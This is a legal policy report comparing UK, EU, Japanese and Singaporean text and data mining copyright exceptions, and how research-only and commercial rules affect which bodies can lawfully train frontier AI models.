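# Research and Noncommercial Copyright Exceptions and Who Can Build Frontier AI Models

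## Training data, copyright exceptions and frontier models

Copyright gives authors, publishers and other right holders control over who may copy their work. Anyone else needs either their permission, usually a paid licence, or a copyright exception, a rule that allows a particular use without permission. Exceptions for quotation, news reporting and teaching have long existed. More recently, several countries have added exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text, images or other data to find patterns and other information. Some TDM exceptions are open to everyone. Others are research exceptions, which cover only research, only certain research bodies, or only research by those bodies. A research exception often carries a noncommercial condition, which requires that the copying serve no commercial purpose or that the body doing it not work for profit.

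*Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) notes that the EU adopted its text and data mining rules in 2019 without addressing generative AI. Those rules now affect generative AI training, a much larger activity. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), training one takes billions of inputs, many of them copyright works. A university may be free to make copies that a start-up would have to license.

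### Training as a series of copies

Training a model on a book takes a long series of separate acts, often by different organisations, and nearly all of them involve copying. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes a supply chain in which creative works are turned into data files, the files are gathered into datasets, and the datasets are used to produce a model, which someone else may then adapt.

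Developers first collect training data. They use crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, or a ready-made collection such as Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages. Some buy licensed data, and some have used pirate libraries. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, the U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 study of generative AI training, identifies several copies made at this stage, as developers download works, move them between storage systems and convert them to other formats.

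Then the developer cleans the data. Software removes duplicates, explicit material, low-quality text, and page elements such as "next" buttons and social media counters. For LAION-5B, a widely used dataset of captioned images, filtering removed 90% of a pool of 50 billion image-text pairs. Developers often copy a work before rejecting it, so a right holder's work can be copied without ever influencing a model. The developer converts the remaining data into tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words.

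Pretraining uses most of the data and computing power. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token, and the program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the right answer more likely. The Copyright Office illustrates this with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*. After "There are few", the program adjusts the weights to make "people" more likely, then does the same for the next word, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Training requires a copy of the dataset on fast storage and brief copies in memory as each batch is processed. Under US law, the brief copies count only if they last for more than a "transitory duration", though this matters little given all the other copies. American appeals courts have held that software kept in memory long enough for a technician to diagnose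 faults met this test, but that a video buffer holding each fragment for at most 1.2 seconds did not.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset to make a model follow instructions or do a particular job well. Collecting and cleaning this dataset raises the same copyright questions. Developers can also fine-tune models they didn't create. Nvidia and the search company Perplexity both built models by further training Meta's Llama 3, and the UK government notes that much of the AI development in Britain consists of adapting models that others pretrained abroad.

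A lawsuit by three authors against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows the sequence of copying at one company. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, then later bought millions of printed ones, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Its engineers made a working copy of each book they selected from this library, then a cleaned copy, then a tokenised copy, which they copied repeatedly during training. The plaintiffs also alleged that the finished models held compressed copies, which the judge assumed to be true for the purposes of the ruling. Anthropic conceded that it would be impractical even to estimate the total number of copies.

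The judge ruled that copying the books to train models was fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying after a court weighs four factors. Scanning the books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but building a permanent library out of pirated copies was not. Whether "AI training" is legal therefore depends on several acts, and one unlawful act can be expensive even if the rest are lawful.

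The most disputed copy is the last one, which may or may not exist inside the finished model. Google told the UK government that its models are not databases and store only "learned relationships" between tokens. That is probably a fair description for most works, since any single work has little influence on the weights. But models sometimes memorise works. The Copyright Office reasons that if a model can reproduce a text nearly word for word without anyone supplying it in the prompt, the text must exist in the weights in some form. The Munich Regional Court took a similar view of song lyrics in a case against OpenAI. In London, the court in *Getty Images v Stability AI* accepted that a trained model could in principle be an infringing copy, but found no evidence that the image model in that case contained any of the works in question. An appeal was pending in March 2026.

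### What copyright covers, and where

Copyright protects expression and leaves facts, ideas and methods free for anyone to use. A journalist may repeat the facts in a rival's article so long as the wording is new. If a model takes only facts and some statistics about English prose from a news story, it may seem odd that training on the story should need the publisher's permission.

Software cannot extract the facts from an article without first copying the article, including its wording. The right to control copying is also very broad. In the EU it covers copies of all or part of a work, in any form and by any means, even if they are temporary. In the UK a compressed file is still a copy if the original creative expression survives in it, and in the US deleting a dataset after training does not undo any infringement. The expression can also be part of what a developer wants from a work. The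 California court found that Anthropic prized the authors' books for the quality of their writing, because customers wanted Claude to write well and it would learn to do so from good writing.

A TDM exception permits the copying a researcher must do to get at the unprotected information. The EU defines mining broadly, as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Stober and Dornis argue that training a generative model is not mining, because mining aims to discover something about the data, while generative training aims to produce more material that resembles it. They acknowledge that the prevailing view in Europe is against them. If they are right, the EU's mining exceptions do not cover the training of generative models by anyone, including universities.

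Copyright is territorial, meaning that the law of the country where copying happens determines whether it is lawful. Even a broad exception therefore covers only copying done in the country that enacted it. If a company copies a British novelist's book in California, American law governs that copy. Because training involves many copies, one model can fall under several countries' laws. For example, a group might assemble the dataset in one country, a developer might pretrain a model on it in a second, and a start-up might fine-tune that model in a third.

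This gives developers some choice over which law applies to them, though some have more choice than others. Large AI firms told the UK government that they train their foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt) outside the UK, usually in the United States. The government thinks smaller developers will find this harder, because researching foreign law and ensuring compliance with it takes resources. British firms that fine-tune on specialist datasets are also less likely to be able to do that work abroad. So a strict national rule may most burden the developers least able to leave, even if it is meant to restrain the biggest companies.

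Several international treaties, which bind most countries including the leading AI economies, limit the exceptions that national legislators can write. Under the treaties' three-step test, an exception must be confined to certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the right holder. On its face, a rule for researchers fits the first step better than a rule for every company that wants to train a model. It may also fare better on the second step if the researchers do not sell anything that competes with the original works.

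Wider exceptions may still pass the three-step test. The general EU mining exception is open to commercial developers unless the right holder has opted out. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, considered it in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered in November, concludes that the test gives no reason to read the exception more narrowly when the copying is for training language models. Szpunar found a special case, no conflict with normal exploitation and no unreasonable prejudice. The opinion does not bind the court, however, and he warned that some of his views on training were provisional. He also advised the judges not to answer the training questions, since nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles.

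### Limits on the user, the purpose and the result

A law can restrict who does the copying, what the copying is for, and what anyone may do afterwards with the product. Debates about research exceptions tend to confuse these three restrictions, and the use of "noncommercial" for all of them adds to the confusion.

The EU's research exception covers only copying for scientific research by research organisations and by cultural heritage institutions such as libraries and museums. Research organisations are universities, institutes and similar bodies that do research on a not-for-profit basis or under a recognised public mission. The UK exception is open to anyone with lawful access to the work, meaning the right to see or obtain it, but it covers only computational analysis for the sole purpose of noncommercial research.

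A company laboratory studying how language models memorise text, with no product in mind, has a plausible case under the British exception but a very weak one under the European exception, because it is the wrong kind of body. A university training a model to sell access to it is the right kind of body for the European exception, but its purpose rules it out of the British one.

A harder case is a university that trains a model purely for research and releases it as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. Two years later, a company builds a paid product on it. Both the user and the purpose qualified for the exception when the university made its copies, and the company never handled the training data. Unless the law also restricts the resulting model, the company may benefit from copying that it could not lawfully have done itself.

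Whether copyright law applies to that company depends largely on whether the model's weights count as a copy of the works it was trained on, which is disputed. Downloading the weights copies no protected work if they contain no protected expression, but if they contain memorised works, the Copyright Office observes that copying them could itself infringe, even for someone who had no part in the training.

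Contracts can restrict the use of trained models more directly. A dataset licence may limit the purposes for which a model trained on the data can be used, and Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds its ordinary permissions from any company whose products have more than 700 million monthly users. But such terms exist only where someone was in a position to impose them, and a researcher relying on a copyright exception does not need to ask permission.

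### The inputs to a frontier model

Permission to copy training data is useful only to developers who have the other resources needed to train a model. A frontier model also requires computing power, skilled staff, and enough capital to pay for everything for months before any revenue arrives.

The Copyright Office traces today's general-purpose models to the discovery that language models improved as researchers added parameters, data and computing power. Researchers usually increased all three together, because a shortage of any one limits the gains from the others. A university with lawful access to every journal in its library therefore gets little closer to building a frontier model if it cannot get the chips to train one, while a company with plenty of chips may place a high value on another million good books.

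The quality of training data matters as well as the quantity, and some developers have reported that it matters more. Books and academic papers rank high because they are edited, rich in facts and varied in subject. Older works whose copyright has expired are free to use but tend to make a model worse at modern language. Developers may be able to manage with less data. In 2023, researchers at Cornell reported that an image model trained on about 70 million openly licensed pictures, under 3% of the number used for Stable Diffusion 2, performed comparably to it. Because the comparison was with an image model of that time, it provides little evidence of what a frontier model would need now.

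Developers can also spend money to make up for a lack of some data. The California court noted that Anthropic could have trained its models without the authors' books, or without any books, by spending more on staff writers, on engineers to improve poor examples, and on energy for extra rounds of training. Copyright may therefore mainly add costs for a rich developer, but for a poor one it can be an entry barrier, which is a cost or restriction that a new developer must overcome to compete with established ones.

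Research-only exceptions might let more organisations train frontier models, because universities and public institutes could use material they could never afford to license. They might instead narrow the field, if start-ups have to pay for data while the largest companies pay easily or train abroad. Or they might make almost no difference, because access to chips and capital already limits who can train these models. European copyright scholars worry about the field narrowing. In the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, written for the same Hungarian case, they warn that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" in which non-European multinationals supply AI as a service and the questions of creators' consent and payment remain unsolved.

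Whether the result is safer is a separate question. A small number of frontier developers may be easier for governments to supervise and less likely to cut corners in a race with one another. But having so few also concentrates control of a powerful technology and leaves fewer outsiders with the means to find its flaws.

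## Who may use the UK and EU research exceptions, and for what

The UK adopted its research exception in 2014, as section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. The EU followed in 2019 with Article 3 of *Directive (EU) 2019/790*, which member states had to write into national law by June 2021. The UK had left the EU by then and chose not to adopt the directive. Both rules let a university copy works it can already read and analyse the copies by computer without a further licence. The main difference is that the UK rule excludes commercial developers based on the purpose of the copying, while the EU rule excludes them based on who does it.

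| Condition | UK section 29A | EU Article 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Anyone with lawful access to the work | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions |
| Purpose | Computational analysis solely for noncommercial research | TDM for scientific research |
| Opt-out by right holders | None | None |
| Acknowledging the source | Necessary unless impossible | No rule |
| Storage | No specific rule | Secure storage; the body may keep copies for research, including to verify results |
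| Passing copies to others | Infringes unless the owner agrees | Outside the exception |
| Contract terms that forbid mining | Unenforceable | Unenforceable |

### Access, purpose and the copies afterwards

Lawful access can cost money. The Intellectual Property Office, in *Exceptions to copyright* (2014), tells British researchers that they will still have to buy subscriptions. The exception removes the need for separate permission to mine a work, but not the need to pay for access to it. In the EU, lawful access also covers anything freely available online, under recital 14 of the directive. Recitals are numbered paragraphs at the front of a directive that explain its aims and guide courts in reading it. A European university can therefore mine much of the public web, but not pirate libraries or paywalled articles it hasn't paid for.

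Many web pages fall in between, because nobody can check whether each one went online with the owner's consent. For these, de Bruijn, Borchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Mine your own business*, propose letting researchers mine whatever is not manifestly illegal. Szkalej (2025), in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining*, makes the more basic objection that researchers who must ask for access still have to ask for permission, which can make the exception useless in practice.

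The British rule is stricter about the purpose of the research, which must be solely noncommercial. Section 29A does not define that term, and no court had applied the section by July 2025, when the copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati surveyed the law. Rosati (2025), in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, derives a meaning from the EU rule behind section 29A. On this reading, the test is the objective reason for the particular use, and the organisation's structure and funding are not decisive. Article 3 has no noncommercial condition, so Rosati accepts that the end goal of the research may be irrelevant in the EU, although a company doing commercial research will usually not qualify because it is the wrong kind of body.

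The two laws also differ on what researchers may do with the copies. Under section 29A, a researcher who transfers a copy to anyone else infringes copyright unless the copyright owner has agreed. A linguist in Leeds who builds a corpus of novels can't send it without permission to a colleague in Glasgow who wants to repeat the analysis, even if the colleague owns copies of the same novels. Researchers can normally publish their findings and analysis code, according to the University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* guidance.

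European researchers may keep their copies to verify results, and member states may appoint trusted bodies to store them. But Article 3 of the European Union directive covers only making copies and extracting material from databases. Recital 15 leaves peer review and joint research to an older exception, which was optional for member states and applies only to noncommercial purposes. A European team can therefore be unsure whether it may show others the data they need to check its work, even though it may keep that data.

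Publishers cannot use a contract to forbid mining that either exception allows. They can take measures to protect their servers, but only as far as security requires. They can also put works behind technical locks, and a British researcher has no right to break one, as Authors Alliance's *Beyond the Exception* (2025) notes. In the EU, de Bruijn and colleagues treat a paywall as a legally protected lock, but not robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a website to avoid. A European university may therefore ignore a notice in that file, but a company relying on the EU's general mining exception would have to obey the notice if it is a valid opt-out.

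Member states may not make researchers compensate right holders for uses under the EU research exception. The reason given in Recital 17 is that any harm to right holders "would be minimal", since only bodies carrying out scientific research can use the exception. The legislators wrote that in 2019, before people were widely worried about research models that could write novels.

### Research organisations and their company partners

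Universities usually meet the EU definition of a research organisation. Any other body's primary goal must be research, or education that includes research. It must also operate on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or pursue a public-interest mission recognised by a member state. Public funding, national legislation or a public contract can be evidence of such a mission. Hospitals that carry out research can qualify.

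A body that meets all this still does not qualify as a research organisation if a company has "decisive influence" over it and gets preferential access to its results. Recital 12 gives the example of a company that can exercise control as a shareholder or member. An institute would not qualify, for instance, if a chip maker owned most of it and saw its results six months before everyone else.

The harder case is a chip maker that pays for one project and has no say in running the institute. As the definition is worded, the institute keeps its status even if the contract lets the sponsor see the results first, because the bar on preferential access applies only to a company with decisive influence. The directive sets no percentage of shares or funding at which influence becomes decisive. It is also unclear whether a company with decisive influence must actually receive preferential access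 before the institute loses its status, since recital 12 excludes bodies where control "could result" in such access. Rosati thinks the possibility is enough. Quintais (2025), in *What Is a 'Research Organisation' and Why It Matters*, expects countries to implement such a complex definition differently, and thinks the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle its meaning.

Recital 11 of the EU directive extends the exception to research organisations working in public-private partnerships, and lets them rely on partner companies to carry out mining, "including by using their technological tools". Rosati reads this to mean that the company may supply tools but the research organisation must do the mining. De Bruijn and colleagues think it also covers mining by the company, so long as the mining is necessary for nonprofit research and the research organisation keeps control of the project. The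 word "including" supports this broader reading, since it implies that a partner may contribute more than tools. Neither reading allows the company to keep the corpus and train a product on it. How far the company may use the results is less clear, and de Bruijn and colleagues list this as an unresolved problem with such partnerships.

### Four cases under both laws

The first example is a university laboratory that wants to train a language model on 200,000 articles from journals its library subscribes to, in order to study how models acquire technical vocabulary. In the EU, Article 3 covers the copying if training counts as mining. In Britain, section 29A covers it if training counts as "computational analysis" and the purpose is solely noncommercial. If a software company pays half the cost and hopes to use the findings, the laboratory is probably still covered in the EU, because recital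 11 allows for this arrangement. In Britain, the company's funding alone may not rule out the exception, but its hope of using the findings might, since Rosati would deny the exception to research with even an indirect or potential commercial purpose.

A nonprofit dataset builder makes copies so that other people can train models. In the UK, it may make copies for its own noncommercial analysis, but publishing the dataset would transfer those copies to others, which section 29A forbids. In the EU, it first has to qualify as a research organisation. The Hamburg Regional Court accepted that the German nonprofit LAION qualified when it assembled a dataset of images and captions.

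Rosati doubts that ruling, partly because no public authority had formally recognised LAION as a research organisation. This objection seems weak, since the definition treats nonprofit status and a recognised public mission as alternatives. A better objection is that collecting web pages indiscriminately produces no new knowledge and so isn't scientific research. But Article 3 covers copies made "in order to carry out" mining, which must include some preparation. That answer is weaker for a group that only gives its dataset away than for one that goes on to study it. Even a dataset builder that qualifies needs permission to publish the works themselves, though it could instead publish a list of web addresses and leave users to make their own copies under whatever law applies to them.

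The third case is a university spin-out, a company that researchers set up to sell something they developed at the university. Article 3 does not cover it. A spin-out normally exists to make a profit, and De Bruijn and colleagues point out that even small companies with a noncommercial purpose fall outside the exception unless they work with a qualifying body. Neither UK nor EU law allows the university to give the spin-out its training corpus.

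It is harder to say whether the spin-out may use a model that the university has already trained. When section 29A was new, the law firm Mills & Reeve advised that commercial use of research results may be possible, but it quoted government guidance telling researchers "to be scrupulous" about whether their original purpose was solely noncommercial. If the founders were drafting a business plan while they made the copies, the exception probably never applied. Rosati would rule out the exception whenever someone uses the results commercially. For Britain, the wording of section 29A fits the law firm's view better, because it covers the purpose of the copying and any later use of the copy, but not later use of what the researcher learned. On that reading, the spin-out may use the model only if the model is not itself a copy.

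A commercial laboratory cannot rely on Article 3 in its own right, whatever it studies. It can join a partnership led by a research organisation, or use the general exception and respect opt-outs. Section 29A is open to it in principle, but a company that sells AI models would struggle to show that a study of AI models has no commercial purpose, even an indirect one. Even if it succeeded, it couldn't reuse the copies to train a product.

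These results affect the spin-out most, because it has neither the university's legal status nor a large company's budget. In *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions*, Margoni and Kretschmer (2022) argue that nobody should need an exception to extract information from works. They warn that the cost of licences would lead smaller European developers to train on older, cheaper and more biased data, or to buy models already trained abroad.

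### The dispute over generative training

Quintais describes the view that generative training is text and data mining as "now largely accepted", though Stober and Dornis reject it and the Court of Justice has not ruled on the point. A university that wins this argument establishes only that it may make the training copies. That does not settle whether it may release the model or whether a company may build on it.

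Rosati concludes that Article 3 does not cover the whole training process. Mining may be part of training, but training involves other acts too, and the exception permits only copying for scientific research. It doesn't permit a research organisation to give its dataset to a company, or a company to train on that dataset, because the company would then be doing the copying, and for its own purpose. The public interest that justifies the exception also doesn't extend to what others do with the results. Rosati expects developers to need licences even for models that begin as research.

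Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future takes the opposite view in *Leveraging Article 3 of the CDSM Directive to build public AI models* (2025). He argues that Article 3 covers acquiring data, preparing it and training on it, because all three count as mining and involve only copying and extraction. Publishing the dataset is a separate act that needs permission from right holders. Releasing the model also falls outside the exception, but Keller argues that it needs no exception, because a model that contains none of the works it was trained on cannot infringe copyright in them. On his view, a university may therefore release an open-weight model to everyone, so long as it does not exploit the model commercially itself.

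Both sides say that Article 3 does not let anyone publish a dataset of copyright works, and Keller does not claim that it lets a company train on a university's copies. Open Future has the better argument about the training copies, because the EU's definition of mining is very broad, Article 3 has no noncommercial condition, and building a model to learn how it behaves is recognisable as research.

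The argument about release is weaker because it depends on the model containing none of the works. If other courts follow the Munich ruling on memorised song lyrics, a university that posts a model online is distributing any protected works the model has memorised, which Article 3 does not allow. The university would have to show that its model had not memorised any, which is hard with a training set of billions of pages.

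Release can also bring duties under the EU's AI Act. According to Quintais, a body that qualifies for the Article 3 research exception avoids most of the Act's copyright obligations, because they mainly concern opt-outs. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. But a research model can lose that exemption if someone later places it on the market, which includes supplying it free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. Quintais thinks such cases will need individual assessment.

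ALLEA, a federation of 61 European academies of sciences and humanities, fears that the dispute over generative AI will damage ordinary research. Its *Statement on the Importance of the Text and Data Mining Exception* (2026), submitted in July to the EU's review of the directive, contrasts generative training with the work of a medical researcher who searches thousands of papers for links between biomarkers and disease, or a historian who analyses millions of newspaper pages. Most such projects do not create an AI model. ALLEA accepts that training may involve some mining, but argues that it also involves other techniques that the law should keep distinct from mining.

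The academies have reason to worry. When de Bruijn and colleagues interviewed publishers, libraries and universities, several parties said they would not have supported the research exception in its current form had they known about generative AI. Separating the two activities might protect the historian, but it would also make it easier for legislators to exclude generative training from Article 3. Universities and public institutes that want to build models could then no longer rely on the exception to train them, even if Keller is right about what it now covers.

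### Research bodies that decline the exception

Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026), in *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, asked European developers which exception they use. They conducted eight in-depth interviews with technical leads, principal investigators and legal or data specialists from six projects that build language models and one that collects publications on climate change. Two of the model builders do not need an exception because they train only on openly licensed, public-domain or specially licensed material. The other five projects need one because they use web pages or other copyrighted material.

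Of those five, only GAMS, a Slovenian project, relies on Article 3 without apparent reservation. PLLuM, a consortium of Polish public research institutions, qualified for Article 3 but chose the general exception because it intended businesses to use its models. SOOFI, a German consortium, began under Article 3 and switched to the general exception for much the same reason. OpenEuroLLM, a multinational consortium, assumes that Article 3 covers its training but avoids data that right holders have opted out. The climate project also avoids such data, to protect its reputation. "We don't want someone to decide we don't qualify for the exception," its interviewee said.

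So four projects that could claim the research exception give up its main advantage over the rule for companies. Some of the pressure to do so comes from the EU's own Digital Europe programme, which funds OpenEuroLLM and requires the resulting model to be available for commercial use. Developers fear that this condition takes them outside the exception. If Keller is right, their caution is unnecessary, but they have no ruling to rely on and would face the consequences of being wrong.

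This caution adds work and expense. Website owners express opt-outs in many forms, some only in a page's small print, and some teams check them by hand. One interviewee estimated that filtering out works with written opt-outs would use a significant part of the whole project's computing budget. Teams relying on the general exception must also delete their copies when the mining ends, which makes it hard to check or improve a model later.

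Researchers have trouble sharing data under either exception. The HPLT project, which had a budget of €6 million to clean and refine web data, produced 50 terabytes of text in 200 languages. Its lawyers could not be sure that other researchers were allowed to have the text, so groups elsewhere have to repeat the work.

Eight interviews are too few to show how common these choices are. Tarkowski also works for Open Future, and the study's stated aims include giving policymakers arguments to defend Article 3. But PLLuM and SOOFI accepted restrictions on their data while building models, which is better evidence of legal doubt than a complaint in an interview.

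Cross-border projects face further uncertainty because each member state wrote its own version of the rules. COMMUNIA's *Barriers to Research* (2026) describes a comparison of 28 European jurisdictions, which found that every EU member state had made its research exceptions narrower than EU law required. That finding comes from an index of ten exceptions, only one of which is for mining. The researchers also presented ten ordinary research scenarios to copyright experts from 21 countries, and for many of the scenarios the experts reached no clear consensus on legality. International teams often respond by following the strictest national law among their members' countries.

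### Contracts and download limits

Contract terms can also hinder researchers who have no interest in building a language model. De Bruijn and colleagues gathered interviews and questionnaires from Dutch universities, the national library, publishers and policy experts, finishing in July 2025. The universities reported that publishers still put bans on mining into their contracts, although EU law makes such bans unenforceable. Ana Lazarova's earlier study of 100 licences, which de Bruijn and colleagues cite, found that only nine permitted mining, while the rest prohibited it, restricted it or were unclear. Libraries often don't know that they can disregard these terms, and some publishers threaten to end negotiations if a library asks to change them.

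Technical limits can restrict research just as effectively. Researchers described one limit of 100 article downloads a day, at which rate downloading a million articles would take about 27 years. Publishers also require researchers to delete the raw data when a project ends, while universities increasingly expect them to keep it so that others can reproduce the work. The Dutch national library was unsure whether a right to read digitised works inside its building includes a right to mine them.

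British universities have similar problems. Authors Alliance found that some were much better able than others to use section 29A, because of uncertainty about the word "non-commercial" and differences in staff and technical capacity.

Keller, one of the experts de Bruijn and colleagues interviewed, said that Article 3 had not so far enabled research that was previously impossible, and that its main benefit was to protect universities against unfair licensing terms.

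## Rules that also cover commercial developers

If companies can lawfully copy the same works under other rules, a research exception gives universities little advantage and keeps few companies out. The advantage is large in Britain, where a company that copies works to train a commercial model generally needs a licence. The EU, Japan, Singapore and the United States all have rules that companies can use, each with its own conditions.

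### The EU's general exception and its opt-outs

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for TDM, whatever the purpose, and to keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The exception does not apply if the right holder has expressly reserved the right to mine the work. For material publicly available online, the right holder must opt out in an appropriate manner, "such as machine-readable means". For other material, a contract or a public declaration can be enough.

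Article 4 applies equally to businesses and universities, so a university that relies on it must respect the same opt-outs as Google. But a university can usually use the research exception in Article 3 instead, which isn't open to companies. If a newspaper opts out, university researchers can still mine its articles, but companies can't. A contract that forbids mining has the same effect, because the directive overrides such terms only for the research exception.

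Publishers often opt out through robots.txt, which blocks crawlers by name. To block every AI company this way, a publisher has to know the name of each one's crawler, including new ones. The file also applies to only one website. A photographer who blocks crawlers from a personal site has no control over copies of the same pictures on a customer's site.

To make opting out easier, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each said on 30 October 2026 that they would honour a shared opt-out from AI training. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, explains that a website adds a group of lines to robots.txt under one agreed name. Those lines can exclude the whole site from training, or everything except, say, the press kit. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the draft standard, and TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* lists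 Anthropic among the companies that will follow it. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had not started to follow it by 1 November. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI describes the scheme as voluntary and says it expects to implement it in the coming months. Websites will have to add the new lines, since a general instruction to all crawlers doesn't count as a shared training preference.

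The scheme could help small developers as well as publishers, because a program can check one standard signal far more easily than it can find opt-outs written in ordinary prose. But if opting out becomes easier, more publishers will probably do it, and companies will then have to license those works or do without them.

Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, defends the opt-out system as a compromise between licensing every work and letting developers mine everything. The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, published the policy brief, and Meta paid for it. Biga concedes that an unrestricted exception might bring more economic growth, but argues that no rule can maximise the benefits to both developers and right holders at once. That argument seems right, regardless of Meta's funding. Biga also points out that creators would keep their rights over infringing output even if the law allowed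 all training.

### *Like Company v Google*

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice began with a 2023 article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. It appeared on one of several Hungarian websites run by Like Company. Someone later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarize the article. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the answer included the dimensions of a pool that the article had never mentioned. Like Company sued, alleging that Google had used its articles to train Gemini's models and to answer users' questions. Its claim rests on an EU right that press publishers have over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles.

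Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court on 3 November 2026 not to answer the two questions about training. He cited the lack of evidence that Google had trained on the articles, and he reasoned that the publishers' right does not cover training because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He still discussed training for completeness and concluded that Article 4 generally permits it.

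Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, identifies two limits in this part of the opinion. Developers must have lawful access to works, so they may not collect them from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protection. They must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts opt-outs made through robots.txt, including those that use Google-Extended, the name publishers can use in that file to keep their content out of Gemini's training. A sentence in a website's terms of use might also be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it.

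The Hamburg Higher Regional Court took a similar approach in its December 2025 appeal ruling in the LAION case. It held that a written reservation on a picture agency's website was not machine-readable with the technology available in 2021, when LAION collected its data. Under this approach, the same reservation could become a valid opt-out once software can read it. That could make compliance harder for a start-up, which might not be able to afford running a language model over the small print of every website it crawls.

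Right holders also need a way to find out whether developers respect their opt-outs. Szpunar refers them to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A summary will rarely be detailed enough for a small publisher to determine whether a developer used a particular article.

Szpunar's views on training are partly provisional and do not bind the Court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the press release issued with the opinion, announced that the judges were starting their deliberations and would give judgment later. The case was still pending on 16 November. If the judges take his advice and decline to answer the training questions, European developers will still have no binding ruling on whether Article 4 covers them.

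Other lawyers disagree with Szpunar about training. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), an analysis of the same case, argues that the mining exception does not fit generative uses under the three-step test. Szpunar found that it passes. Until the Court decides, his opinion supports companies that train in the EU but does not give investors certainty.

A developer allowed to train on an article may still infringe copyright through what its chatbot later does with it. Much of the opinion concerns chatbots that fetch articles from the web while answering a question. Szpunar would find infringement if the chatbot got past a paywall or a block on scraping, or if its answer reproduced the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needed the original. Repeating the article's facts would be lawful.

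He believes this would give publishers a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, disputes this. Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may lose visitors from search. A chatbot that loses one publisher can also use another. Schrepel counts 34 points in the opinion with claims about the market, 18 of them without a source.

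The objection is good for live answers but weaker for training, because publishers can use Google-Extended to refuse training without disappearing from Google's search results. Still, opting out earns a publisher money only if developers want its particular articles enough to pay for them, and a developer with billions of other pages may not.

### Japan's test of enjoyment

Japan has had a data-mining exception that covers companies since 2009. In 2018 it replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which took effect in January 2019. Anyone may use a work in any way, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it nor to let someone else enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example. Unlike someone who copies a novel to read it, a developer that copies the novel so that a program can calculate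 patterns in its language is not enjoying it in this sense.

The wording of Article 30-4 does not distinguish between commercial and noncommercial use, so a company may train a model for sale on the same terms as a university that trains one for study. Right holders have no general opt-out, and the article does not expressly require lawful access. It also covers more than copying, so a dataset builder may pass works to other developers for analysis. Section 29A forbids this in Britain, and neither EU mining exception covers it.

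Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs set out the exception's limits in its 2024 guidance, *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*, which does not bind the courts. Under the guidance, Article 30-4 does not apply if one of a developer's purposes is enjoyment, even if the developer also has another purpose. For example, a developer might fine-tune an image model on one illustrator's drawings so that it reproduces recognisable parts of them. The developer is analysing data, but also intends other people to enjoy the illustrator's expression. Imitating only the illustrator's general style is different, because copyright does not protect style.

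Article 30-4 also excludes uses that would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. The clearest example is a developer copying, without paying, a database that its owner sells for data analysis. Under the guidance, a developer may also lose the exception if it evades a publisher's block on AI crawlers to collect articles, and there is reason to think the publisher will sell a database of those articles for analysis.

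Under the guidance, authors cannot remove their works from the exception just by objecting to training. In the EU a valid opt-out works whether or not the right holder has anything to sell, while in Japan a block on crawlers matters mainly when it protects a market for data. This leaves most of the web open to Japanese start-ups, although they may still have to pay for the best-organised collections. Universities would too, since the limit applies to every user.

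The rule on pirated works is less strict than in the EU, but the guidance urges businesses not to collect training data from sites they know to be pirate sites. A developer that uses such sites is more likely to be held responsible if its model later produces infringing material.

### Singapore's computational data analysis exception

Singapore's exception, in sections 243 and 244 of its Copyright Act 2021, is open to any user for any computational data analysis, commercial or not. The Act defines this to include using a program to extract and analyse information from a work, and using the work as an example to improve how a program handles that type of data, such as training a program to recognise images.

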